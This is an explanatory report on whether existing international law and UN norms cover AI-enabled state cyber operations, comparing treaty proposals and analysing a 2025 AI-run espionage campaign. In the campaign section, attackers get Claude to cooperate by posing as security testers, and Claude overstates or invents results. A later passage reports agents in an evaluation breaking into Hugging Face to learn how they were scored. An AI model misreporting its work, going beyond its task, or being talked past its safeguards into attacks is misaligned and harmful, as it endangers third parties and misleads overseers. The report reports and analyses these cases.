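# Does existing international law adequately govern AI-enabled state cyber operations?

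## The rules for state cyber operations and what the UN has said about AI

States break into one another's computer networks to spy, steal, disrupt public services and, in wartime, support attacks by other means. No treaty deals specifically with these operations, so the binding rules come from general international law, most of which is older than the internet. Since 1998, states have negotiated at the United Nations over how those rules apply and what voluntary commitments to add. Artificial intelligence (AI) now performs a growing share of the tasks in these operations, which has intensified an old dispute about whether the existing rules are enough. Many Western governments argue that they are and that the main problem is getting states to obey them. In 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a new treaty to protect civilians. Russia, with support from China, also wants a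 binding agreement, but a very different one.

The question is hard to answer partly because "adequately" is ambiguous. A rule can apply to an operation while states disagree about what it requires, and even an agreed rule does little for a victim who cannot show who broke it. At the UN, states have agreed a good deal about which rules apply, but much less about what those rules require and how to prove who broke them.

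### What AI does in a cyber operation

In a typical cyber operation, the attackers survey the target's systems, find a weakness, write code to exploit it, get in, move through the network, and then copy, alter or destroy data. AI can do any of these steps. At the lowest level of automation, an operator uses a language model to draft a deceptive email or repair some attack code, and does the rest by hand. At a higher level, software searches for unknown flaws and builds working exploits, while people still choose the target and the timing. At the highest level, people set an objective and the AI system carries out most of the steps itself, choosing each one based on what it has just found. An espionage campaign in 2025 came close to this.

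The term "AI-enabled cyber operation" covers the whole range. "Autonomous cyber capability" is a narrower term for a tool that can act without a human directing it in real time. Such a tool need not involve modern AI, since a self-spreading worm also fits the definition.

Where an operation sits on this range matters because several of the rules depend on what a state knew or intended. Intent can be judged in the usual way when a person chooses every step, but a system that chooses its own steps may enter a hospital network that nobody meant to touch. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks held that July, Singapore's delegate says that AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, allows thousands of cheap simultaneous attacks, and lowers the skill needed for phishing, malware and reconnaissance.

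### Law, norms and the Tallinn Manual

Binding rules come from treaties and from custom, meaning general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Custom prohibits coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The law of state responsibility determines when conduct counts as the act of a state (attribution) and what that state owes the state it has wronged. International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and applies only once a conflict has begun.

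All of this extends to information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's usual term for "cyber". In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), the member states reaffirmed by consensus that the Charter, sovereignty and the principle of non-intervention apply to states' use of ICTs. They added that an operation that falls short of a use of force may still breach other principles, but they did not say where the thresholds lie.

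The 11 UN norms of responsible state behaviour, by contrast, are voluntary. Ignoring one may damage a government's reputation, but it is not in itself a breach of law, so the victim cannot on that ground alone demand reparation or take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful responses that the law permits against a wrongdoing state). States agreed in the 2025 report that the norms do not replace or alter their legal obligations, or restrict conduct the law allows. According to the UN transcript for the second day of the July 2026 talks, the European Union gave the example of ransomware. A state that uses it to interfere coercively in another state's affairs breaks binding law; under the norms, states should also not use such tools to disrupt critical infrastructure.

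States disagree about whether some conduct is covered by binding law or only by a voluntary norm. One norm says that states should not knowingly let others launch harmful operations from their territory. Japan's delegate said at the same meeting that states already have a legal obligation of due diligence to prevent this. Other states accept only the voluntary norm, and the 2025 report lists due diligence as a topic for further discussion.

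The *Tallinn Manual* sets out rules that, in the view of the international law experts who wrote it, already bind states, with commentaries recording where they disagreed. The experts wrote in their personal capacity, and the manual is neither law nor a set of commitments, although people often cite it as one or the other. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College directed the project, and NATO CCDCOE, the military alliance's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, led the drafting. The first edition, in 2013, covered the gravest operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place in armed conflict. The second, which nineteen experts produced in 2017 according to NATO CCDCOE, added the everyday incidents that fall below those levels.

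The centre says the Manual gives its authors' views, not those of NATO or any government. The Manual has the authority of good scholarship, so a court or a foreign ministry may find it persuasive but is free to reject it. When a government adopts one of its rules in a published position, that government's statement, rather than the Manual, counts as evidence of the law. The centre announced a third edition in December 2020 and planned to spend five years on it. In September 2025, the latest items in the centre's public account of the Manual were still the 2017 edition and a plan for a practical reference work for cyber commands.

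### From expert groups to a permanent forum

The UN did most of its early work through Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small bodies of government-nominated experts who could report only by consensus. Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe (2026) count six GGEs on ICT security in *Existing and potential threats*, a history for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The first broke up in 2004 without a report, and the second reported in 2010. In 2013 a group that included the United States, Russia and China accepted that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of ICTs, and all later work builds on that agreement.

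The 2015 group added the 11 norms. It also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, but did not name IHL, the body of law they belong to. The omission was an early sign of the next group's disagreements. That group, which met in 2016 and 2017, could not agree on how the law applies, above all on self-defence, countermeasures and IHL, and ended without a report.

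The General Assembly then ran two parallel processes, a sixth GGE and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that every member state could join. Both reached consensus in 2021. The GGE finally named IHL, though cautiously. Its members noted that IHL applies only in armed conflict, asked for more study of how and when its principles apply to ICTs, and added that recalling those principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. They also wrote guidance on how to carry out each norm.

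A second OEWG worked from 2021 until 11 July 2025, when it adopted its final report by consensus. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) records that the General Assembly has since endorsed the report and the plan for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, and scheduled the Mechanism's first meeting for March 2026.

The 2025 report leaves open whether existing law suffices. States discussed the need to consider whether there are gaps in how the law applies, and to "further consider" additional binding obligations, "if appropriate". This wording keeps the subject on the agenda for governments that want a treaty, without requiring governments that see no gaps to concede that any exist.

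The consensus behind the norms is broad, but Cuba's delegate objected in July 2026 that not all member states had taken part in the GGEs and that the norms those groups drew up lack universal acceptance. The objection has some merit for 2015 but less today, because the OEWG was open to all member states and repeatedly reaffirmed the norms.

### The norms that bear most on AI

Under norm (c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs. Attackers commonly work through rented servers and hijacked household devices in third countries, as Switzerland's delegate pointed out in July 2026. An AI system could route an operation through many such machines quickly. A host state violates the norm only if it knows about the operation, and a fast operation may be over before any host state learns of it.

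Norms (f), (g) and (h) concern critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. States should protect their own and answer appropriate requests for help from a state under attack. They should also refrain from ICT activity that intentionally damages another state's critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public, but the 2015 text applies this norm only to activity "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law. The norm's scope therefore depends on rules whose meaning states dispute. The word "intentionally" is also hard to apply when software, rather than an officer, selected the system that failed.

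Under norm (i), which covers supply chains, states should take reasonable steps to keep ICT products trustworthy and to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions. In 2025, states proposed safeguards under this norm against the misuse of commercial intrusion tools, covering their development, sale, export and use. They did not say whether a general-purpose AI model that can write exploits counts as such a tool. The question matters a good deal because most users of such a model have no interest in breaking into computer systems.

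Norm (j) encourages the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and the sharing of remedies. Prompt reporting helps only if someone has time to fix the flaw, and AI makes that less likely. The EU's representative told the July meeting that new models are used to exploit previously unknown flaws almost as soon as they are discovered. Switzerland's representative said that current models overwhelm many software providers, especially open-source maintainers, and so endanger timely repairs. In the norms section of the 2025 report, states elaborated on territory, infrastructure and supply chains but added nothing on reporting vulnerabilities.

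### Where the UN texts mention AI

AI appeared late in the UN's reports on state cyber operations. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, the newer technologies in the 2013 GGE report are botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cloud computing. Their summaries of the 2010, 2015 and 2021 GGE reports do not mention AI. The second OEWG's first annual report, in 2022, refers to "new and emerging technologies" that give attackers more openings.

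The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the discussion more concrete, and delegates began to talk about language models that help criminals and spread misinformation. States including El Salvador, Germany, Czechia, Japan and France raised autonomous decision-making. China, Russia and a group for which Nicaragua spoke objected that discussing AI strayed from the OEWG's mandate into the work of other UN bodies.

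The 2025 final report's sections on threats, norms and law mention AI in only two paragraphs, both on threats. Paragraph 26 begins by stating that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves". It then says that AI and quantum computing are expanding opportunities for development, but could also affect international security by creating both vulnerabilities and security solutions. It adds that large language models and generative models have lowered the barriers to malicious activity, and gives AI-generated malware and deepfakes as examples. States also stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data. Paragraph 27 lists AI among the technologies that make data protection more pressing.

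Most of the paragraph reports what "States noted" or "underscored", but the sentence on language models opens with "It was also noted", which leaves open who noted it and how many agreed. The examples are limited to malware and deepfakes, which a person makes with AI's help. The paragraph does not mention autonomous decision-making, which several governments had raised two years earlier.

None of the 11 norms mentions AI, and neither does the report's section on international law. The rules still cover AI-enabled operations, because they concern what states do with ICTs, whatever software they use. Brazil's delegate credited the norms' long life to this focus on conduct rather than technology. But the same focus has left states without a recorded common view on the questions AI makes harder, such as what a government intended when it set a goal and an AI system chose the means.

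### The July 2026 plenary and after

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and AI came up repeatedly. Hardly anyone disputed that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and easier. Switzerland went further than the 2025 text and said that malicious actors use AI for sophisticated "or even autonomous" operations. Participants disagreed over whether this calls for new rules.

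Switzerland's delegate argued that AI does not require new norms, because the existing ones were not written for a particular technology and are generally broad enough to cover it. Botswana said the 11 norms, together with the Charter and existing law, were sufficient to govern state conduct. South Korea and the Pacific Islands Forum wanted states to carry out their existing commitments before drafting more, though neither addressed AI norms specifically.

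China asked for new norms, listed AI's impact on cybersecurity first, and proposed barriers around the most advanced models. Three years earlier, it had been among the states that considered AI to be outside the forum's remit. Türkiye proposed that the mechanism consider voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying high-capacity models, and limits on access to their most sensitive capabilities. Some governments took intermediate positions. Thailand was open to discussing additional norms for emerging threats, and Brazil saw room for both implementing existing norms and writing new ones, as long as there is consensus. Brazil also wanted the mechanism's recommendations to be as technology-neutral as possible.

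The 11 existing norms mostly concern how states behave, while the Chinese and Turkish proposals extend to how AI models are built and released. This difference helps explain why states disagree about which AI issues the mechanism should take up. Estonia's delegate said the mechanism should deal with AI's effect on cyber threats but is not a forum for negotiating rules on AI governance. Switzerland warned against duplicating other work, naming the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brazil, by contrast, wanted to bring discussions of AI and cybersecurity now under way outside the UN into the mechanism, where every state has a seat.

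Discussion now moves to a smaller format, the mechanism's two thematic groups. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that the institute drafted with AI tools and then checked, gives the first group's topic as emerging ICT threats and the impact of technological developments on critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt are due to guide that group. UNODA lists the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026, so neither had met as of 5 December. The groups can send draft recommendations to the plenary, which decides by consensus, so a new norm on AI would need both China and Switzerland to agree.

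## The calls for a new treaty from Microsoft, Russia and China

Any norm on AI that the thematic groups recommend would be voluntary, like the existing 11. Brad Smith, Russia and China have argued that states also need new binding obligations, though they want very different ones. Two of the proposals exist in writing, Smith's from 2017 and a Russian one from 2023, and neither contains a rule on AI.

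### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Smith (2017) presented *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention* to security professionals at the RSA Conference in San Francisco on 14 February 2017. He called North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony a turning point, because a state had attacked a private company over a film. Microsoft's accompanying post, *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), added two later developments: the 2015 international dispute over state theft of companies' intellectual property, and the 2016 hacking connected with the democratic process.

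In 1949, governments adopted the Fourth Geneva Convention to protect civilians in wartime. Smith wanted a similar convention for peacetime, because that was when the attacks he described took place. IHL did not cover the attack on Sony, since there was no armed conflict. Other law did apply, but rules such as non-intervention protect states, and none forbids attacks on private companies as such. The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure came closer to what he wanted but was voluntary. Smith hoped for a deal between the United States and Russia first, and then a global convention that would make the recent norms binding and add to them.

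Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks. Governments would also report software flaws to vendors rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. Microsoft's outline of the convention also called for restraint in developing cyber weapons and a commitment to non-proliferation.

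An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish the evidence against the state responsible. Smith compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, and wanted experts from governments, companies and universities to staff it. He thought governments would stop these attacks only if they expected to be exposed.

He also called on technology companies to become a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere, helps no government attack any of them, and gives everyone security updates. His reason was that private companies own most of the infrastructure and respond first when a state attacks it. Microsoft, for example, had gone to court to take control of 60 fake internet domains that attackers were using.

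Smith took the proposal to the UN that November. By 1 December 2017, Microsoft was describing norms as a valid and timely option and a way to make progress towards the convention. States never opened negotiations on the convention, but the industry pledge went ahead. In April 2018, Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect all their customers and not to help governments attack innocent citizens and enterprises. The word "innocent" makes the pledge looser than Smith's original formula of "zero percent offense".

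### What Smith's commitments would mean for AI

Smith mentioned AI once, in passing, as an issue that was bringing the industry together. In the written version, Microsoft presented machine learning only as a way to detect attacks. Even so, several of the commitments would affect AI-enabled operations today.

The proposed ban on attacking companies and infrastructure is defined by the target, so it would apply whether a person or an AI system carried out the attack. It would not prohibit espionage against another government's ministries or settle what a government had intended when an AI system strayed from its target.

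The duty to report vulnerabilities would make the biggest difference. A government with a capable model can search widely used software for unknown flaws in bulk, and the convention would require it to report every flaw it found to the vendor. Taken literally, the ban on exploiting flaws would end a large part of state hacking, including espionage, which probably helps explain why governments did not take it up. AI has weakened one reason for keeping flaws secret, since a rival's model may soon find the same ones. But it has also made reports harder for software providers to handle, as Switzerland warned at the July plenary.

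Restraint and non-proliferation are harder to apply. Both assume that somebody builds a distinct weapon and could decide not to build it or pass it on. A general-purpose model is not a distinct weapon, and if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy it. A government that develops no cyber weapons could still use a commercial model to write attack code when it wanted to.

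The industry pledge may matter more now than in 2017, when Smith spoke mainly for companies that ran networks and cleaned up after attacks. AI developers also supply a tool that attackers use. If they promised not to help with attacks on customers anywhere, they would have to refuse offensive cyber work for every government, including their own.

### Russia's convention concept

The ambassadors of Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria sent the Secretary-General an updated concept for a convention on international information security (United Nations, *Letter dated 15 May 2023*, 2023). The Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, available in an unofficial English translation, outlines possible provisions but is not a draft treaty. Gronke and Steinbrecher's *International law* (2026), a UNIDIR chapter on the OEWG's legal debates, also names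 Venezuela as a co-sponsor, and one of its two lists of co-sponsors includes Cuba.

Much of the outline would turn UN norms into binding duties. States could not use proxies for wrongful acts, harm one another's computer emergency response teams or plant hidden functions in products. On critical infrastructure, the outline, at least in translation, goes further than the UN norm, because it would prohibit intentional damage even when that damage breached no other obligation.

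Other provisions have no counterpart in Smith's proposal. Each state would have a sovereign right to manage "its information and cultural space" under national law. States would refrain from hostile propaganda and from "unsubstantiated accusations" of wrongful acts, particularly when used to justify sanctions. The listed threats include information that harms a country's political and social foundations or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

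According to Digital Watch's *Russia, along with four like-minded countries, submits new convention*, the sponsors first argue that current international law has gaps that a treaty must fill. Iran's delegate explained this reasoning more fully at the plenary's July 2026 session on international law, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate said that ICTs cross borders, attackers are anonymous, attribution is complex and private companies are increasingly involved, and argued that general principles do not resolve all the legal questions that follow. The delegate added that states would not have negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime if existing law had been enough.

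That last point is weaker evidence than Iran suggested, because the Convention against Cybercrime does not settle the dispute here, which is over what states may do to each other. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) explains that the convention concerns how governments help one another investigate crimes.

The special features of ICTs are a better argument for a treaty, but a state can recognise them and still oppose one. Israel's delegate told the same meeting that cyberspace is unique and that rules from the physical world should not automatically apply to it, but rejected a new instrument. Anonymity is largely a problem of evidence, and a treaty would not solve it unless it gave somebody the means to gather that evidence.

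The concept does not mention AI. It comes closest in its list of threats, which includes free public tools for computer attacks and instructions for using them. A downloadable model that writes exploits would fit that description, but none of the proposed duties deals with such tools. The concept also objects to manufacturers that conceal vulnerabilities in their products, but it does not require governments to report the flaws they find, so a government could keep any number of AI-discovered flaws secret.

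### China's position and the AI proposals of 2026

China has backed the idea of a binding instrument, though it did not submit the concept. Gronke and Steinbrecher record its support for the proposal in the OEWG. In the group's final cycle, which ended in July 2025, China was again among the states that saw gaps in the law and wanted focused discussion of new binding obligations.

A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned in *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that AI is lowering the threshold for cyberattacks and for conflict between countries. It called for international rules that "keep pace with the times" and for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models, but did not ask for a treaty. The new norms and barriers around advanced models that China sought at the July plenary could also be voluntary.

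The paper also promotes "digital sovereignty", which includes each state's right to choose its own AI technologies without having to take sides. In a summary, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the ministry presented this as the next step after China's earlier principle of cyber sovereignty. In the paper itself, the ministry added that private-sector governance should not replace governance by states.

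Russia continued to press for binding agreements at the plenary, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information security association. NAIIS wants new obligations to draw on the ideas in the convention concept. Russia made its main AI proposals elsewhere. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) that the resolution leaves out military uses of AI.

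Russia also wants a protocol to the Convention against Cybercrime that would cover criminal uses of AI. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, writes that talks will start in Vienna on 18 January 2027. Adoption is a long way off, because the parties can consider a protocol only once 60 states have joined the convention. By 18 November 2026 three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Even if both initiatives succeed, they will do little about a government that uses AI against another state's networks, because the protocol concerns crime and the other initiative excludes military uses.

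### Whom each treaty would protect

Smith wanted to protect civilians, and the companies that serve them, from governments. The Russian Federation's concept mainly protects states' sovereignty, stability and control over the information that reaches their citizens. It also includes privacy and free expression, but would let states restrict expression under national law to protect national security, public order, health or morals. The concept cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on the same grounds, but it omits the Covenant's condition that they be necessary.

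The proposals also differ in how they treat online content. Smith objected to the Sony attack partly because it punished free expression, and his commitments cover attacks, theft and software flaws. Russia and its co-sponsors treat some information as a threat in itself. A treaty based on their approach could cover AI-generated articles and videos as well as AI-run intrusions, and governments would decide which content harmed society.

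Smith's investigators would include people from companies and universities, and they would publicly name the responsible state. The Russian concept places verification under the UN, on the basis of the sovereign equality of states. It suggests review conferences and permanent bodies in which every party takes part, so an accused state could help judge its own case. Under the concept, states could not blame a country solely because an operation came from its territory. This is sensible because attackers often use other people's machines. States would also have to substantiate accusations, but the concept sets no standard of proof.

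The two sides are closer on attribution than this suggests. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that Cuba and Nicaragua proposed a multilateral attribution mechanism in the OEWG, and Cuba's delegate raised the subject again in July 2026. Some of the resistance to Smith's organisation would come from Western governments. Australia, Denmark and France hold that a state has no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution, and a public investigator would often need that evidence.

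### Could states verify and agree a cyber treaty?

Sceptics doubt that anyone could check compliance. The IAEA can account for nuclear material because it is physical and hard to make. Attack code is easy to copy and hide, and it can look much like the tools that defenders use to test their own systems. AI makes inspection harder because the same model can repair a flaw or exploit it, so an inspector who found one on a government's servers would learn little about whether it was meant for attack or defence. To check promises not to stockpile flaws or develop weapons, inspectors would need access to intelligence agencies' computers, and it is hard to imagine any major power agreeing to that.

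Promises about use are easier to defend because they can matter without inspections of arsenals, as the Fourth Geneva Convention's ban on attacking civilian hospitals does. Smith's organisation would likewise have investigated attacks after they happened. But the victim of a peacetime cyberattack may not know who is responsible, whereas people under bombardment usually do, so a rule against such attacks would be only as good as the investigations behind it. Russia and its co-sponsors leave the details of verification to the negotiations, so they have not yet answered the objection.

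Many governments also want to keep their cyber capabilities. According to the United Nations transcript, the UK's delegate said in July 2026 that states have the right to use them within the limits of international law. Smith could cite the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to conduct or support the theft of intellectual property by hacking, a principle the G20 endorsed two months later. The promise shows that rivals can agree on a narrow ban, but it was a political pledge and did not cover spying for national security. The Russian concept largely avoids the problem of governments wanting to keep their cyber capabilities, because it places no limit on developing or possessing them.

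Another worry is that treaty negotiations would weaken existing law. If states announce that a treaty must fill gaps, a government accused of an attack in the meantime can reply that no rule yet forbids it. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* praised the OEWG's outcome partly because it avoided treaty negotiations while states were still working out how existing law applies. Digital Watch reported that, in the last days of those talks, delegations complained that the draft no longer mentioned IHL but still included minority proposals for a new convention.

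The worry has some basis. In July 2026, Cuba's delegate called for a binding instrument and, in the same statement, rejected the "automatic" application of international law and IHL to cyberspace, while insisting that the dispute was only over how the law applies. But a treaty need not adopt that position, since its drafters could begin by reaffirming the existing rules.

For small states, the burden of negotiating is itself an objection to a new treaty. Kiribati sent three people to the plenary. Its delegate said that three years of talks on the cybercrime convention had taken nearly everything the country had to give and left its networks "not one day better defended". Kiribati does not oppose new obligations in principle, but it wants help understanding existing law before it has to judge whether there are gaps.

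The fear of state control over information applies mainly to the Russian version and is the objection best supported by the text. interface's *From launch to delivery* describes the Russian and Chinese vision of information security as state-centric and authoritarian. Russia's concept lists the absence of institutional mechanisms for "de-anonymization" among its threats. Portugal's delegate, by contrast, told the July plenary that states have a binding duty to protect anonymous expression.

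Supporters could reply that negotiators rarely adopt a first proposal unchanged. Meduza reports that Russia wanted the cybercrime convention to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got a treaty on hacking and fraud. This is less reassuring because Russia has not accepted the result. It now seeks a protocol that would add extremist activity and the "rehabilitation of Nazism" to the list of crimes, according to Antipov.

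Several governments hold that states can both apply existing law and write new law. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt took this view in the OEWG. Brazil's delegate repeated in July 2026 that there is "no contradiction" between the two, since states can keep working out how current rules apply and add special ones if they find they need more clarity. There is good precedent for this, since states wrote special treaties for the sea, civil aviation and outer space without setting the UN Charter aside.

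Cameroon and Malawi would consider new obligations if careful study revealed real gaps and states broadly agreed on how to fill them. Malawi's delegate did not expect the law itself to be the main problem, and said the most significant gap today is between legal consensus and practical implementation.

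## The case that existing law is enough, tested on an AI-run operation

Governments that see no need for a treaty argue that the law is the same whether an officer, a script or an AI agent broke into a network, so AI needs no rules of its own. On 22 July 2026 the EU (2026) told the Global Mechanism that international law is "fit for purpose in this digital age". It named sovereignty, non-intervention, the ban on the use of force and due diligence among the rules that apply, and did not mention AI.

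States outside Europe also hold this view. Gronke and Steinbrecher list Israel, Colombia, South Korea and Japan among the states that stressed in the OEWG that existing law is sufficient. In the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), Australia called existing treaties and custom "comprehensive and robust". It argued that they let a victim identify a breach, attribute it, seek a peaceful settlement and respond lawfully. Braverman, in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* as the UK's attorney general, added that custom can adapt to new technology because it develops with what states do and say. That is a good answer to the complaint that the rules are older than the internet, but it depends on states saying what they think the rules require.

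Khotcholava wrote for UNIDIR in October that 37 states had published a national position (*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, 2026). The African Union and the EU each adopted a common position in 2024. Counting those, the EU says over 100 states have published a view, alone or jointly.

Few governments have said how they would apply the law to autonomous tools. Haataja (2024) observed in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, that states generally had no public policy on such capabilities. Australia does address speed in its position, where it quotes a former attorney-general's argument that a state may defend itself before a devastating cyberattack that could begin in a "split-second".

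The United States has not committed to a view on whether sovereignty is a rule in its own right. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, traces this stance to a 2021 position that cyber operations may break international law "in certain circumstances". He writes that Washington has since opposed creating a thematic group on international law within the Global Mechanism.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

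Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, wrote about autonomous cyber tools before language models could run an attack. His *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) concludes that the rules on sovereignty and intervention still cover the use of tools that work without real-time human direction, because people program the tools and decide to use them. He was less sure what follows when a tool does something nobody intended.

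Haataja reached a similar conclusion after also considering the law on the use of force and self-defence. He argues that autonomy raises no new legal issues but makes the existing ones more complex and violations more likely, especially when AI produces effects that nobody predicted.

In November 2025 the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held a workshop on the same subject, mostly about armed conflict. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), some participants thought AI changes the degree of cyber operations but not their kind, because the possible effects stay the same. Others wanted to keep the question open, arguing that AI is changing quickly and unpredictably and that the number of attacks may soon exceed what states can cope with. The paper concludes, in line with the first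 group, that there is no qualitative difference that would challenge existing law.

The second group has a point about the number of intrusions. Several legal tests depend on how serious an operation's effects were, and an attacker with cheap AI could carry out thousands of intrusions that each fall below the threshold. Braverman said that the "overall scale and effect" of an operation matters, but that helps a victim only if many small intrusions count as one operation.

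### The 2025 espionage campaign

On the workshop's second day, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a case that tests these arguments well. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

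People chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and, once a person had approved it, breaking in. People spent two to ten minutes on their part. They also approved the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. They had got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms who were testing defences.

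Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. Just Security notes that some outside researchers questioned the campaign's effectiveness for this reason. The legal analysis relies only on the intrusions that succeeded.

Attribution comes first, because these rules bind states. The campaign was the state's act if an intelligence agency ran it, or if a private group ran it on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Anthropic's term "state-sponsored" does not show which of these applied, if either did, since a sponsor may only provide money. Schmitt argues that autonomy makes no difference to this test, because it depends on the relationship between the state and the people conducting the operation.

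AI can still change what evidence is available. The attackers relied mainly on open-source tools, which probably leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. But they also used a commercial service whose owner could study their requests, and an attacker with a downloaded model would leave no such record. Anthropic's report did not set out its evidence for the link to China, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson dismissed the accusation as "unfounded speculation".

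Suppose China did direct the group. Some scholars disagree, but cyber espionage is generally not considered unlawful in itself, as Schmitt notes. On that view, the campaign was unlawful only if the way the group spied broke some other rule.

Sovereignty is the most likely candidate and the one on which states differ most. The African Union holds that any unauthorised access by a state to ICT infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, and Kurosaki attributes the same view to France. On that view, China broke the law as soon as Claude gained access. Most Western states instead require physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function such as holding elections or collecting taxes. Copying data would not normally meet that test, and the hidden user account that Claude created in one database probably would not either. The UK does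 not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule of international law.

To violate the rule of non-intervention, an operation must concern matters that a state is free to decide for itself, such as its economic policy, and it must be coercive. In a 2019 letter to its parliament, which Schmitt quotes, the Netherlands defines coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not otherwise do. Braverman would also include operations that deprive a state of control over such matters, even if they do not force it into a particular decision. Secretly copying files neither compels a state to act nor deprives it of that control, and Braverman expressly distinguished coercion from routine information-gathering.

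The campaign was not a use of force under any mainstream view. Australia's test, set out in the United Nations compendium, is whether an operation's scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. Nothing Anthropic reported comes close to meeting that test.

Due diligence could matter if China neither ran nor directed the group but knew about it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in cyberspace* (2026) describes the duty as concerning activities that adversely affect other states' rights. Whether it covers spying therefore depends on the dispute over sovereignty, because if states have no legal right to be free from spying, the operation infringed no right. The question might also arise for the United States, where the company whose model did the work is based. But the United States could hardly have breached such a duty before it knew of the operation, and Anthropic banned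 the accounts as it found them and alerted the authorities.

So the campaign probably broke none of these rules as most Western governments interpret them, even if China ran it. The same would be true if human hackers had done the same things, which supports the claim that AI makes a difference of degree. But showing that the law applies does little for the victims if it permits what happened to them. Their governments could still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions, but not with countermeasures.

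Kurosaki argues that AI will make this harder for Western governments to accept. If a foreign agency copied the weights of a country's best model, the original would go on working, so the theft would fall below the usual threshold even though the thief had gained the capability. He thinks custom is moving towards the African Union's view. That seems premature while the United States and the UK, two of the states with the most to lose from such a rule, hold back. But if he is right, a serious gap in the law will have closed without a treaty.

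### If the agent had shut down a hospital

In a hypothetical variant of this operation, the agent uses stolen passwords to move from network to network, leaves its assigned targets, and disables a hospital's computers in peacetime. Anthropic reported nothing like this, but agents can exceed their task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

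Attribution is still simple if a military or intelligence unit launched the agent. According to Schmitt, the operation is the state's act whether or not the unit could have foreseen the result. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, adds that a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. Attribution is harder if a private group launched the agent, because a state that told the group to spy on a chemical company can argue that it never told the group to attack the hospital.

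The rule on sovereignty deals with the accident fairly well. Schmitt argues that a breach does not require intent, so the attacking state is responsible even if it never meant to touch the hospital. He reasons that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the fairer it is for that state, rather than its victim, to bear the risk. Some doubt remains about how much harm is enough. Physical injury to patients would clearly count, and on the prevailing view so would a permanent loss of functionality. An outage might not count if staff restored the system the next morning and nobody was hurt.

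A government that rejects the sovereignty rule would find it much harder to say that the accident was unlawful. Braverman gave "causing hospital computer systems to cease functioning" as an example of what could be a prohibited intervention. But she was describing operations that restrict medical care "coercively", and on Schmitt's reading a state cannot coerce another by accident. The Dutch definition also implies intent, since it requires the goal of changing the target state's behaviour. Under Australia's wording, the effect alone might be enough, because it covers means that "effectively deprive or are intended to deprive" a state of control. If a patient in Manchester lost treatment because of a foreign state's runaway agent, the British government might therefore struggle to name the rule that state had broken.

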